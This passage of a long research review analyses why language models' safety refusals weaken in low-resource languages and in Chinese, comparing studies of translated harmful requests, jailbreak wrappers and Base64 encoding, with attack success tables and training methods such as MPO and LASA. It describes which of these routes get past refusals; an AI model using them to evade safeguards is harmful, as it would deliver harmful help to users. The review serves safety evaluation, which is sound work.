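The gap barely existed before safety training, because the base model answered most harmful requests in every language. Imitation training then cut the rate of harmful answers by 20.0 points in high-resource languages and 9.8 in low-resource ones. (The paper prints 23.0 for the larger reduction, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting rate.) An imbalance in safety data can't explain this difference, since both groups of languages had equal amounts.

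The results were even worse for the data-shortage explanation when the model was trained in one language at a time. Safety data in a high-resource language made the model safer only in high-resource languages. Safety data in a low-resource language had no clear benefit in any language, including the one used for training. This contradicts the explanation's most basic prediction, that training on Hausa safety data should make a model refuse harmful requests in Hausa.

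Reinforcement learning made the model worse than imitation alone because the reward model couldn't judge replies in low-resource languages. It picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. If a reward model can't tell good replies from bad in Igbo, training with it can't teach a model to refuse in that language, however many Igbo examples the reward model has seen.

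Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining, which includes too little text in low-resource languages for the model to make use of safety data later. They tested this with ALMA, a LLaMA-2 model with additional pretraining on multilingual text. After the same imitation training, ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in low-resource languages and 55.0% in high-resource ones. Both figures are 2.4 points lower than LLaMA-2's, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. The additional text may have been too little, or in the wrong languages, to narrow the gap. But the experiment supports the pretraining explanation less well than the paper suggests, and the stronger evidence for it is indirect.

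The equal-data result also has weaknesses, because it comes from a model that seldom gave a usable answer. LLaMA-2 was so poor at following instructions that, after imitation training, only 37.8% of its replies in high-resource languages and 28.2% in low-resource ones were relevant. Multiplying the averages suggests that refusals rose from about 7% to 16% of all replies in high-resource languages, and from about 5% to 8% in low-resource ones. The training still worked better in languages where the model had more text.

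Poor machine translation may also be part of the reason that training on low-resource languages failed. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation adds noise, and if the translator garbles Kamba, a model given equal numbers of French and Kamba examples still gets worse data in Kamba.

Self-Defence succeeded with far fewer examples, probably because it started from ChatGPT, which had already been through extensive safety training. At least 88% of ChatGPT's replies to MultiJail's plain requests were also valid in every language. LLaMA-2's base model had neither advantage. Safety data in a language seems to help most when the model already knows that language, so the remedy depends on pretraining even if pretraining isn't the whole cause of the gap. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* is consistent with this. It found that how well a model could match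 sentences with their translations predicted how far its English-only training would carry over to another language.

### The same data used differently

A group led by the Harbin Institute of Technology tested whether the training method matters when the data stays the same. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, first measured how strongly a model prefers a safe reply to an unsafe one. For a request *x*, a safe reply *y* and an unsafe reply *z*, their reward gap is

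*RG = log p(y | x) / |y| − log p(z | x) / |z|*

where *p* is the probability the model assigns to a reply and the vertical bars give its length in tokens. Dividing by length matters because refusals tend to be short. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reward gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. An average token of the safe reply was thus almost five times as probable as one of the unsafe reply in English, but only about 5% more probable in Swahili.

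The group then translated 100 preference pairs into six languages and trained the model on all 700 pairs with several methods. DPO learns from the pairs in each language separately. The group's own method, MPO, trains the model to bring its reward gap in each language closer to its original gap in English, while keeping its internal representations of English requests nearly unchanged. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail, in percent, for six of the languages.

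| Llama-3.1-8B | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap before training | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| ASR before training | 14.60 | 20.32 | 16.83 | 52.38 | 49.52 | 37.78 |
| ASR after DPO | 6.35 | 3.17 | 2.54 | 15.87 | 22.86 | 37.14 |
| ASR after MPO | 2.22 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 4.76 | 12.38 | 10.79 |

DPO repeated the pattern that Shen and colleagues found. With equal data in every language, it removed most of the failures in Chinese and Arabic, about half in Bengali and almost none in Swahili. MPO used the same pairs and cut the Swahili failure rate to 10.79%. One hundred Swahili pairs were therefore enough for a large improvement when training also drew on the model's English behaviour, so a shortage of Swahili safety data seems unlikely to be the main obstacle in this model.

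DPO's failure in Swahili may be specific to MultiJail. On AdvBench-X, another set of translated harmful requests, DPO lowered the attack success rate in Swahili from 48.56% to 18.23%, while MPO lowered it to 5.37%. Zhao and colleagues also count irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so some of the attacks counted as successful in Swahili may not have produced harmful answers. MPO still trained on Swahili text, so its results don't show that such text is unnecessary.

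Data quality seems to matter more than quantity. When the group translated the training data with three models of different sizes, the other methods' results varied considerably, while MPO's stayed fairly stable. One of the three was the NLLB model that Shen and colleagues used, which strengthens the suspicion that noisy translations contributed to their result. Adding more pairs helped less and less, and the other methods eventually got worse. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study of Hindi that also found quality more important than scale.

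Zhao and colleagues also tried other languages in place of English as the source of the reward gap. Llama-3.1's average ASR fell from 31.91% to 5.98% with English and to 16.99% with Arabic, but rose to 58.20% with Bengali. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Chinese worked better than English. Apparently the model must already refuse reliably in the source language, and for a Chinese-built model that language need not be English.

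### Safety training and hidden states

*The Hidden Space of Safety* (Verma and Bharadwaj, 2025), from LG's AI lab in Toronto, looked for the effect of unequal safety data inside models. It compared models before and after alignment, the stage that includes safety training, by measuring how far apart toxic and harmless sentences lay in the final layer's hidden states. The sentences were in English, Chinese, German and Hindi. Verma and Bharadwaj report large differences between high- and low-resource languages, which they attribute to mostly English preference data, and they recommend fine-tuning in each language.

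Verma and Bharadwaj's comparison before and after alignment can show that safety training affects some languages more than others, but it can't show that the amount of data is responsible, because they did not vary the data. Shen and colleagues controlled the amount and got uneven results across languages from equal amounts. Toxic sentences also differ from harmful requests, since a polite question can ask for help with a crime.

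Aziz and colleagues also call the explanation incomplete, because in the models they studied, the hidden states for lower-resource languages already contained information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. More safety data might still help such a model, but mainly by training it to act on that information.

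## Do models built in China refuse better in Chinese?

DeepSeek and Qwen models are safer in Chinese than in English on some sets of harmful requests and less safe on others. On plain requests, however, they generally lose less safety than American models do when the language switches from English to Chinese. This fits the imbalanced-data explanation, but the evidence is weak because developers don't disclose their safety data.

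Chinese-built models offer a natural test because they learned from far more Chinese text than the models the DAMO, Tencent and USTC groups first studied. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 91.8% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, compared with 76.0% for GPT-4o. On MMLU, a similar test in English, R1 led by less than four points.

Models built in China probably have more safety training data in Chinese than other models do. DeepSeek's staff wrote the questions for their internal safety test in Chinese, then translated them into English. They may have prepared their safety training examples the same way, though this isn't clear from DeepSeek's report.

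The imbalanced-data account predicts that a model with plenty of Chinese safety data will refuse about as well in Chinese as in English, or better if most of the data is Chinese. The English-centric account predicts that the model will refuse at best as well in Chinese as in English, unless it has a second centre built around Chinese.

### DeepSeek on questions from a Chinese standard

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest safety advantage for Chinese over English. Eight of its nine authors work in mainland China (five at Beihang University, two at 360 AI Security Lab and one at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences), and the ninth works at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Their dataset, CNSafe, has 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English versions, and its categories follow a Chinese standard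 for generative AI services. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses, which the paper calls the attack success rate. The averages weight the four categories equally.

| Category | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 4.5 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 59.5 |
| Discrimination | 14.1 | 21.1 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4 | 11.2 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
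| Infringing others' rights | 6.1 | 9.4 | 19.7 | 66.1 |
| Average | 9.3 | 12.9 | 22.5 | 62.2 |

Ying and colleagues report an average gap of 21.7 points between English and Chinese, but nearly all of it comes from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3's gap is under four points. They also state that English was worse in every category, but V3 did slightly worse in Chinese on commercial misconduct.

V3 and R1 share the same base model, so later training must help explain why V3's gap is 4 points and R1's is 40. Ying and colleagues suggest that R1's visible reasoning makes it less safe. That could explain why R1 is worse than V3 in both languages, but not why its unsafe rate is 49 points higher in English and only 13 points higher in Chinese. R1's later training may have preserved Chinese refusals better than English ones, perhaps because more of the safety data was Chinese.

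R1's English rate may be specific to CNSafe. DeepSeek's internal test had 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them without the company's external filter. If its Chinese rate there was also about 22%, its English rate was about 28%, less than half the CNSafe figure. DeepSeek also tested R1 in 50 languages, and it scored at least 60 out of 100 for safety in all of them, but DeepSeek doesn't compare English with Chinese in its discussion of the results.

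Jailbreak instructions removed most of R1's language gap, much as they did for ChatGPT in 2023. On 1,000 CNSafe questions rewritten as attacks, the attack success rates against R1 were typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English.

CNSafe compares languages only for the two DeepSeek models. Ying and colleagues also tested Doubao, Hunyuan, Moonshot, Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B, but they give only one figure per category for each. These figures are apparently for Chinese, because the R1 average given beside them, 22.5%, is R1's Chinese average. The five models' averages run from 3.6% for Qwen-Max to 26.6% for QwQ-32B, so Chinese-built models differ widely even in Chinese.

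### Jailbreak wrappers and bare questions

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2025), Huang, Yang and colleagues at the University of Sydney and the University of Tokyo found that most models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, were less safe in Chinese than in English. They wrote or collected 32 harmful questions in English, translated them into Chinese by hand, and placed each one inside a jailbreak prompt in the same language. They put every question to each model 25 times, and human reviewers labelled the replies.

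With the full wrapper, attacks on R1 succeeded 84.8% of the time in Chinese and 69.1% in English. For Qwen-Max, the rates were 89.3% and 79.7%. GPT-4o was also more vulnerable in Chinese (38.5%) than in English (32.2%). Gemini 1.5 Pro was slightly less vulnerable in Chinese (76.6%) than in English (79.1%), although the paper's abstract calls the Chinese disadvantage consistent.

Huang and colleagues find it paradoxical that R1 and Qwen-Max score well on Chinese benchmarks but fail so often in Chinese. They suggest that safety training may not cover the euphemisms, homophones and coded slang that Chinese internet users have developed to get around keyword filters. This may be a real weakness, but it probably doesn't explain their own results, because their Chinese questions were close translations of English ones, checked for similarity of meaning, and so probably contained little coded slang.

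The wrapper is a more likely cause. Huang and colleagues ran a baseline that appears to consist of the bare questions. On it, R1's ASR fell to 15.3% in Chinese and 10.8% in English, and Qwen-Max's fell to 1.3% and zero. Qwen-Max's Chinese failures were 10 replies out of 800, which could all have come from one question. The American models had larger gaps on this baseline. GPT-4o's ASR was 6.6% in Chinese and zero in English, and Gemini's was 15.3% and 4.7%. The wrapper therefore widened the gap in the Chinese-built models and slightly narrowed or reversed it in the American ones.

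One possible reason is that a complicated wrapper works only if the model understands it. Deng and colleagues found that translating their wrapper template made it less effective, especially in low-resource languages. A model that is very good at Chinese may be less safe because it follows a Chinese wrapper more faithfully.

### Qwen on translated requests

Tests of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B give conflicting results even without wrappers. Wang and colleagues at LMU Munich found that it complied with 9.6% of harmful requests in English and 14.9% in Chinese on PolyRefuse, their set of machine-translated prompts. In the Tsinghua tests, Yang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 4% in English and 3% in Chinese on MultiJail, and 9% in English and 8% in Chinese on a translated version of HarmBench.

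The Tsinghua difference is too small to show a Chinese advantage. Nearly all of the rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per language, so the difference between 4% and 3% would be one prompt. The gap in PolyRefuse is about 30 of its 572 test prompts per language. That is hard to attribute to chance, but it could still come from the prompts.

PolyRefuse takes its harmful prompts from well-known English collections such as AdvBench, published in 2023. Developers may have trained their models to refuse those prompts or similar ones, and that training may not carry over fully to Chinese translations. MultiJail's prompts also come from English, but native speakers translated them. Ying and colleagues based CNSafe on a Chinese standard and designed it for Chinese social conditions. On PolyRefuse, CNSafe and Huang and colleagues' 32 questions, the Chinese-built models did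 better in the language closer to the questions' origin. But Qwen2.5-7B did no worse in Chinese than in English on MultiJail or HarmBench, which both originated in English.

Larger Qwen models provide better evidence of a Chinese advantage. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, ran all 315 MultiJail prompts on two Qwen models and two American ones. The table shows the percentage of responses that were unsafe.

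| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.67 | 4.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.67 | 3.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.94 | 12.70 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.40 | 7.94 |

Both Qwen models were safer in Chinese, and both American models were safer in English. The differences are only 7 to 15 prompts per model. But all four models received the same translations, so a flaw in the Chinese prompts can't easily explain why only the American models were less safe in Chinese.

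Inability to answer in Chinese doesn't explain Qwen's low rates either. When Yoon and colleagues tested versions of these models without the refusal direction, Qwen2.5-72B gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of the English prompts and 64.4% of the Chinese ones, and Qwen3-32B to 78.7% and 75.9%.

General caution in Chinese may explain some of the advantage. On 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, Qwen2.5-72B refused 12 in English and 25 in Chinese. But Gemma refused 22 in English and 37 in Chinese, and it was less safe in Chinese, so refusing more harmless requests doesn't always make a model safer.

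Qwen2.5-72B had a lower unsafe rate in Thai (3.17%) than in Chinese, although it had presumably seen much less Thai text. Imbalanced data would explain this only if Alibaba also used a lot of Thai safety data, or if Chinese safety training carried over unusually well to Thai. Gemma was also safest in Thai, so the Thai prompts may have been less effective.

### The Chinese penalty compared with American models

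The raw rates of harmful answers depend on both a model's training and the prompts. The table therefore shows each model's Chinese rate minus its English rate, so a positive number means more harmful answers in Chinese. Comparing this difference with that of American models on the same prompts removes some of the prompts' effect. Where there are two models, the number is their average.

| Prompts | Chinese-built models | Change in points | American models | Change in points |
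|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, larger models | Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-32B | −2.7 | Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B | +3.7 |
| MultiJail, small models | Qwen2.5-7B | −1.0 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 |
| Translated HarmBench | Qwen2.5-7B | −1.0 | Llama-3.1-8B | +5.0 |
| PolyRefuse | Qwen2.5-7B | +5.3 | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B | +6.4 |
| 32 questions, bare | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Max | +2.9 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | +8.6 |
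| 32 questions, full wrapper | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Max | +12.6 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | +1.9 |

In all five comparisons without a wrapper, the Chinese-built models did relatively better in Chinese, so the studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. In both Huang and colleagues' bare questions and Yoon and colleagues' tests, Chinese-built models had a smaller safety penalty in Chinese than other models did, although only the Qwen models in Yoon and colleagues' study were safer in Chinese than in English.

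The evidence for this pattern is weaker than its appearance in all five comparisons suggests. Three of the comparisons use the same two small models, and one of those three depends on about one prompt. On PolyRefuse, Gemma-2-9B's harmful compliance rose by only 2.7 points in Chinese, less than Qwen's, so the average rise for the American models is higher only because of Llama.

### Chinese content rules and newer models

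A model can refuse more in Chinese because its developer follows Chinese rules on political content, but those refusals are weak evidence of whether it will help with fraud or violence. Pan and Xu (2026), cited in *PowerBench* (2026), found that Chinese-developed models are more likely to decline questions about China's politics in Chinese than in English. *PowerBench* tested requests unrelated to Chinese politics and found that models refused about as often in Chinese as they did on average across its eight languages. That result pools 22 models, so it doesn't isolate the Chinese-built ones.

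A model that follows Chinese rules can seem better at refusing in general if it is tested only in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecom company China Unicom, tested models on risky questions based on those rules. Qwen2.5-32B gave no harmful replies, while Llama-3.3-70B gave them 6.9% of the time. Llama's rate was 10.2% on questions about violating prescribed values and 2.5% on questions about discrimination.

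Political rules can't explain all of the gap between English and Chinese on CNSafe. R1's unsafe rate was 45 points higher in English for violations of core socialist values, but it was also 46 points higher for infringing others' rights and 41 points higher for commercial misconduct. However, all three categories come from the same Chinese standard, and a developer preparing to meet it has a reason to train on each in Chinese. The gap could therefore reflect Chinese safety data aimed at that standard more than a general ability to refuse in Chinese.

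DeepSeek's official service filters conversations by checking them against a keyword list and sending suspicious ones to a second model for review. In the company's own test, this lowered R1's unsafe rate from 25.2% to 8.5%. Huang and colleagues used the developers' official interfaces, so their results may include the effects of such filters, which could work better in one language than another.

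Newer Chinese-built models also differ in how safe they are in Chinese. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) measured unsafe rates in Chinese of 11.1% for Qwen3.5, 12.9% for MiniMax-M2.5, 23.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 28.4% for Kimi-K2.5. Kimi refused almost three times as often as DeepSeek but was still less safe, so a high refusal rate in Chinese doesn't guarantee few harmful answers. The benchmark doesn't test English, so it can't show whether Kimi or the newer DeepSeek models do better in Chinese than in English.

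*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, found that Chinese-developed models refused 94.7% to 99.7% of the time on its refusal tasks, while American models refused 39.5% to 50.4% of the time. The tasks cover both region-specific and universal harms. On a separate test of resistance to adversarial prompts, GPT-5.4 scored 100%, while several of the Chinese-developed models scored between 40% and 70%.

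### What undisclosed safety data leave open

The results count against the simplest English-centric account, in which refusal always works best in English. If Qwen3-32B refused Chinese requests only by mapping them onto English representations, it should not have been safer in Chinese than in English on the same prompts. A model that also has representations centred on Chinese could produce this result, as could one whose refusals don't depend on any particular language.

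These results support the imbalanced-data account less than they seem to. As with ChatGPT, the safety data are secret, so the account's defenders can explain either result. Even if models built in China reliably refused better in Chinese, that would not show whether Chinese safety data or Chinese pretraining text was the cause, since a Chinese developer is likely to use plenty of both.

Yoon and colleagues have run an experiment that researchers could adapt to separate the two. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B's base model, each on a single mixture of 80,000 examples. Both mixtures contained the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, and the other 20,000 examples were safety examples for one copy and ordinary instructions for the other. They wanted to measure how much safety training reduces helpfulness, so they didn't vary the language of the safety examples. Training one copy with Chinese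 safety examples and the other with English ones would test the imbalanced-data account directly, and it would need only eight graphics processors of the type they used.

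## Does a model's understanding reach languages that its refusals do not?

Some small models understand harmful requests in languages where they often fail to refuse them, but the gap is probably smaller than the published figures suggest. Yang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, gave Qwen2.5-7B safety training in English, Chinese and Korean, and it still answered 57% of harmful requests in Swahili. The figure fell to 13% when they added a small classifier, trained on the same three languages, that detects harm from the model's middle layers. Those layers must therefore have held some information about harm in Swahili that the model wasn't using to refuse. However, Qwen2.5-7B is poor at Swahili, and some of the replies counted as harmful may have been nonsense.

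### From encoded text to other languages

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's abilities carry over to a kind of text but its refusals do not. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard code for writing data as letters and digits, so the explanation originally had little to do with foreign languages.

They gave models 32 harmful requests in Base64 and asked for replies in the same code. GPT-4 helped with 34% of them, up from 3% in plain English, and Claude v1.3 helped with 38%, up from none. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, helped with only 3%, the same as in plain English. It usually couldn't read the code, and 91% of its replies were unclear. To give harmful help, a model had to understand the code but not reliably refuse requests written in it.

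When only the request was encoded in Base64, GPT-4 still refused 88% of requests and helped with 9%. Mismatched generalization is therefore a matter of degree, and a test of it has to compare how far refusal transfers with how far understanding does.

Wei and colleagues listed translation as another example but didn't test it. They noted that developers had reported safety training carrying over between languages, but took the Base64 results as a sign that this transfer might be limited. They called their evidence indirect because they couldn't examine the inner workings of GPT-4 or Claude.

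Human languages are a less clear-cut case than Base64. Developers probably included almost no Base64 in their safety data, but they may well have included some French or Chinese. A model can also understand a language only partly, so it might answer a harmful request because its refusals didn't transfer to that language or because it misunderstood the request.

Deng and colleagues at DAMO cited the idea that a model's understanding reaches languages its refusals do not in 2023, without testing it directly. Several of the Tencent researchers behind XSafety also worked on a 2023 study of whether GPT-4's safeguards hold when people chat with it in cipher. Yang and colleagues made the mismatch between understanding and refusal their main explanation for unsafe answers in low-resource languages, and designed a training method called LASA (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment) to overcome it.

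### Harmful help depends on comprehension

Deng and colleagues found indirect evidence that a model must understand a request to comply with it, which is one half of the idea. When they used Google Translate to put their English role-play template into the language of each request, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest fall in low-resource languages. One would expect this if ChatGPT followed the template less well in languages it knew less well.

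This experiment doesn't test the other half of the idea, that refusal transfers less than understanding. The template works mainly by setting a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, which Wei and colleagues treat as a separate kind of failure, competing objectives. Machine translation may also have garbled the template most in low-resource languages. If so, part of the fall would reflect the translator's limits rather than ChatGPT's.

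Another result from the same study fits mismatched generalization better. That account predicts that harmful answers peak in languages a model understands only moderately well, and Llama2-chat shows this peak. On plain requests, 2.22% of its replies were unsafe in high-resource languages other than English, 4.55% in medium-resource languages and 1.69% in low-resource ones. The share of invalid replies rose across the same groups, from 5.71% to 28.57% to 33.12%.

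The unsafe rate still peaks in medium-resource languages when only valid replies are counted, at 6.4%, compared with 2.4% in high-resource languages and 2.5% in low-resource ones, so incoherent replies in low-resource languages don't fully explain the peak. The peak depends on Arabic, with 23 unsafe replies to 315 prompts, and Korean, with 15. Thai, the third medium-resource language, had only five, fewer than Chinese. ChatGPT and GPT-4 show no such peak, perhaps because they understood even the low-resource languages well enough to answer.

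### Finding the layer where meaning dominates

Researchers can compare understanding with refusal more directly by looking at a model's hidden states. Yang and colleagues located the semantic bottleneck by grouping the hidden states at each layer both by query, with all translations of a query together, and by language.

They measured how well each grouping fits with the silhouette score, a standard measure of clustering. For a point *x*, the score is

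*s(x) = (b(x) − a(x)) / max(a(x), b(x))*

where *a(x)* is the average distance from *x* to the other members of its group, and *b(x)* is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the point lies close to its own group and far from the others. A negative score means that it lies closer to another group. Averaging over all points gives each layer *l* one score for grouping by meaning and one for grouping by language. The semantic bottleneck is the layer where

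*S<sub>meaning</sub>(l) − S<sub>language</sub>(l)*

is largest.

The table uses a small example with invented distances to show how the choice works. There are two requests, A and B, each in English and Swahili, so each layer has four points. The distances in each row are the same from any of the four points, so one point's score is also the layer's average.

| Layer | To its translation | To the other request, same language | To the other request, other language | Meaning score | Language score | Difference |
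|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 1 | 5 | −0.25 | 0.78 | −1.03 |
| Middle | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.78 | −0.25 | 1.03 |
| Late | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.50 | −0.36 |

In the middle layer, the English version of request A is at distance 1 from its Swahili translation, 4 from the English version of request B and 5 from the Swahili version of B. Grouping by meaning gives *a* = 1 and *b* = (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5, so the score is (4.5 − 1) / 4.5 = 0.78. Grouping by language gives *a* = 4, the distance to the English version of B, and *b* = (1 + 5) / 2 = 3, the average distance to the two Swahili points, so the score is (3 − 4) / 4 = −0.25. The difference between the two scores, 1.03, is the largest of the three, so the middle layer is the bottleneck.

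In the real models, the bottleneck was at layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Across seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it was between 44% and 68% of the way through the network. Changing the translation tool hardly moved it.

Translations of the same query group together in the middle layers. This finding is more informative than the existence of a bottleneck, because the rule always picks some layer as the bottleneck. Neither score involves harm, so the bottleneck's location doesn't show whether a model could use this grouping to refuse.

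### From hidden states to refusals

LASA's second stage tests whether harm can be read from the bottleneck. Yang and colleagues freeze the model and train a small neural network on its hidden states at that layer. The network turns each hidden state into a single number *z*, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) is its estimate of the probability that the request is harmful. For a request with label *s*, where 1 means harmful and 0 harmless, training minimises

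*−[s log σ(z) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(z))]*

which penalises confident mistakes most. The classifier is tiny compared with the model, adding well under 1% to its parameters.

In the third stage, the researchers train the model itself to reply using both the request and the classifier's output. If the classifier flags a request, the system adds a sentence telling the model that the request is harmful and to refuse in the user's language. Otherwise the model replies normally.

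LASA thus combines a harm detector with a written warning. Despite its name, it doesn't make the model's original refusals respond to meaning. This simpler design makes the result easier to interpret, because the warning can help in Swahili only if a classifier never trained on Swahili can still identify harmful Swahili requests.

### Testing languages left out of training

The researchers trained every method on English, Chinese and Korean and tested it in ten languages. The safety data consisted of harmful questions with refusals written by GPT-4o, along with ordinary instructions included to preserve general ability. The comparison methods included KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which trains a model on individual replies labelled desirable or undesirable and doesn't need pairs, and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), which trains a model to imitate good replies while contrasting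 them with bad ones.

The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail, in percent. The average covers all ten languages.

| Model and method | English | Thai | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 4 | 3 | 27 | 56 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KTO | 0 | 1 | 11 | 57 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ORPO | 0 | 1 | 12 | 45 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LASA | 0 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 2.5 |
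| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 13 | 17 | 39 | 46 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KTO | 1 | 1 | 9 | 19 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 1 | 0 | 13 | 28 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LASA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 1.7 |

After KTO, which included neither Thai nor Swahili, Qwen answered 1% of the Thai requests and 57% of the Swahili ones. This contrast is weak evidence about transfer, because Qwen answered only 3% of the Thai requests before KTO. Llama's results are better evidence, because the share of requests Llama answered fell from 17% to 1% in Thai and from 46% to 19% in Swahili. Refusal therefore transferred to both languages, but less completely to Swahili.

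The headline result for Llama is a fall in average attack success from 24.7% to 2.8% across MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. KTO alone lowered it to 4.4%, so more than nine-tenths of the improvement didn't require the classifier. The main evidence that the bottleneck helps comes from the languages where ordinary training worked worst.

Yang and colleagues also ran LASA's third stage with KTO, ORPO and plain imitation of safe replies. Comparing each method with and without the harm signal isolates the signal's effect better than comparing LASA with competing methods. The table makes this comparison for Swahili, with results averaged across MultiJail and HarmBench.

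| Training method | Qwen, no signal | Qwen, with signal | Llama, no signal | Llama, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 65.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| Imitation | 59.0 | 15.5 | 41.5 | 19.0 |
| ORPO | 50.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 18.5 |

The signal lowered the Swahili rate in all six comparisons, by 22 to 46 points for Qwen and 7 to 22.5 points for Llama. This is good evidence that the middle layers contained usable information about harm in Swahili, and that ordinary training in three other languages had left much of it unused. Neither condition included Swahili safety data, so the amount of such data can't explain the improvement.

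### Where harm is readable, and in which models

On Llama, Yang and colleagues trained the classifier at the bottleneck and at four other layers, two nearer the input and two nearer the output. Attack success was lowest at the bottleneck and rose as the classifier moved away from it in either direction. With the classifier at the final layer, it was 8.0%, higher than with KTO alone. A likely reason is that the final-layer classifier missed harmful requests in the untrained languages and the model had learned to rely on its output.

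This shows that a classifier trained in three languages works best in other languages when it reads the middle layers. It doesn't establish the researchers' claim that ordinary safety training fails because it acts on surface text. KTO's training examples are text, but the training can change any part of the network, including the middle layers.

Other studies of hidden states have found more mixed results. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) agrees that languages share safety features most in the middle layers, but reports that the safety signals are strongest in other layers. Yang and colleagues found that harmful requests in English and Swahili cluster together in Llama's middle layers, separate from harmless ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) instead reports only a weak connection between prompts in the languages it studied and the way models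 represent harm in English. Both this finding and the clustering are correlational.

The LASA group also asked whether harm becomes easier to read as a model's Swahili improves. They tested the classifier on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and compared its accuracy in Swahili with each model's score on a Swahili version of MMLU, a broad exam. They fitted the curve

*H = c · (1 − a · e<sup>−bM</sup>)*

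where *H* is the classifier's accuracy, *M* is the exam score, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants chosen to fit the data. Accuracy levels off at *c*. The shortfall from that ceiling is *c · a · e<sup>−bM</sup>*, so each extra point on the exam removes the same fraction of what remains. Improvements in Swahili should therefore help a lot at first and progressively less later.

The curve fit closely, with an *R*² of 0.988, meaning that it accounts for 98.8% of the variation in accuracy. But the paper lists only six sizes of Qwen2.5, so the curve was probably fitted to at most six points, and a curve with three adjustable constants can easily pass near six points that rise and then level off. For Thai and the Qwen3 models, the average *R*² was about 0.90. Larger models also improve in many ways besides their Swahili, so better Swahili may not be why they detect harm better.

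Even a perfect fit wouldn't test the mismatch, because the curve relates a model's ability in Swahili to the accuracy of an added classifier, which doesn't decide whether the original model refuses. To show that a model's understanding reaches languages that its refusals do not, researchers would also have to plot the model's own refusal rate against its ability in each language. Mismatched generalization predicts that refusals would lag behind ability.

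### How much Swahili did the models understand?

Yang and colleagues consider the models' understanding of low-resource languages adequate because Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% on MMLU in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. Its Swahili may be weaker than that average suggests. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, a study from Tongji University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, measured its Swahili score on a similar exam at 34.9%, where guessing would give 25%. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 90.0% in English, 76.8% in Thai, 66.4% in Bengali and 14.0% in Swahili.

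KTO's effect on Qwen follows these scores fairly well. The attack success rate against Qwen more than halved in Bengali but didn't fall at all in Swahili, the language Qwen knew least. KTO did transfer to Swahili in the LASA study's Llama model. A close relative of that model, Llama-3-8B, solved 30.4% of the Swahili mathematics problems, about twice Qwen's share. If refusal transfers about as well as understanding does, that counts against mismatched generalization. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers two models and few languages, but poor comprehension could explain much of what looks like a failure of refusal alone.

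A model that barely knows Swahili shouldn't be able to give much harmful help in it, so the 57% needs a closer look. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o label each reply as safe or unsafe. Their instructions match Deng and colleagues' but omit the "invalid" label for irrelevant or incoherent replies, so GPT-4o had to label those safe or unsafe too.

One reply presented as a LASA success on Qwen is a Swahili sentence that translates roughly as an apology for not knowing what to ask for. The reply is harmless, but it hardly shows that the model understood the request and refused it. Some of the original model's Swahili replies are also garbled. People checked GPT-4o's labels on 200 of Llama's replies, apparently 20 per language, and found 96.5% correct overall but only 80% correct in Swahili. The paper reports no such check for Qwen, whose Swahili is weaker.

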